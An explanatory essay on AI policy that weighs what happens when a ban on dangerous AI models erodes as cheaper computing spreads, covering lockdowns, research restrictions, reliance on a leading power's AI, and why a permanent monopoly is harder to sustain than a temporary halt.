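Suppose a ban has held for some years, and an ordinary computer can now train or run a forbidden model. Four outcomes are possible, although a government might try to combine some of them.

Critics predict that the lockdown will spread to all computers. For that, the government would need device makers to block unapproved software, a way to retire the open machines people already owned, similar laws in other countries, and public support. Bostrom expects people to accept extreme measures after several spectacular disasters, but thinks the will to act may never appear without such clear evidence. That is a problem for anyone who fears an AI catastrophe with no survivors, because there may be no smaller disaster beforehand to serve as a warning.

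The government could restrict AI research instead of computers, by trying to stop anyone from finding or sharing better methods. This could work only if few people were able to make the important discoveries. Some defenders think that stopping large investments would be enough, and that a strong social stigma, like the one around nuclear weapons, would keep most talented people away. Matthew Barnett doubts this because small experiments and freely shared papers produce much of the progress in algorithms. He thinks stopping that progress would require policing what people normally consider free speech.

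Nuclear research is a mixed precedent. Since the 1970s, scientists have studied how to enrich uranium with lasers, which might one day make it much easier to build a bomb in secret. They can generally publish basic research on this, and no very cheap method has appeared. So far, the difficulty of the physics may have protected the world as much as any control on knowledge. Such controls also have to begin before anyone makes the dangerous discovery.

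**The dominant power relies on stronger AI.** *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this might work. Cheaper computing lets more people reach a given level of performance (the *access effect*). For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper computing also lets everyone do more with the same budget (the *performance effect*). The developers with the most compute therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and have some time to prepare. They might use a strong model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

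This outcome requires the leader to keep building AI, stay ahead, and get its defenses to everyone in time. Even a large lead may not help where attack is much easier than defense, which Pilz and colleagues suggest may be the case in biotechnology. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defense eventually wins. If small amounts of compute prove dangerous, Aarne and Petrie expect the world to depend on police and intelligence agencies that use AI. This could be less intrusive than a general lockdown or far more so, depending on what those agencies are allowed to watch.

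The ban could fail if a government raised the limit, as the United States did with its computer export rules in the 1990s, or kept the law but stopped enforcing it. This would be acceptable if researchers had learned to build AI safely by then, or if the danger had been exaggerated. Otherwise the ban would only have delayed the catastrophe. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement and the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

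### Why a permanent monopoly is more exposed

Scher and colleagues propose a temporary halt, to be lifted after researchers have been solving alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods work, and the world has strong controls on misuse and a monitored international project. They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want governments to prepare for one that lasts decades.

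The difference this makes is easy to calculate. Suppose that chips and methods must improve by a factor *R* before ordinary devices become dangerous, and that together they improve by a factor *g* each year. A halt lasting *T* years can end before that happens if:

*g* < *R*^(1/*T*)

With the gaming card's figure of 9,600 for *R*, a ten-year halt could tolerate a 2.5-fold improvement every year, a 30-year halt 36% a year, and a 100-year halt less than 10% a year. A monopoly meant to last forever can't tolerate any steady rate of improvement.

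A monopolist also tends to make *g* larger, because its discoveries can leak. The countries it excludes have a strong reason to catch up. Matthew Barnett compares this incentive to the one that sustains tax havens, which persist although most governments would like to eliminate them. He expects the rewards from AI to be far greater. Countries in a worldwide halt would also be tempted to cheat, but they wouldn't be watching a rival grow richer and stronger from the technology they had given up.

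If a monopolist only wants to keep its lead, having stronger AI may be enough. To prevent *all* independent AI, it would have to lock or monitor every machine indefinitely, and its own AI would make the monitoring cheaper. The entrenchment objection therefore applies most strongly to a monopolist that wants to prevent all independent AI.

A halt can also last longer than anyone intended. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Matthew Barnett thinks the same could happen with an AI pause, since nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He tentatively concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require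 a global police state. He would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent catastrophe, but didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.
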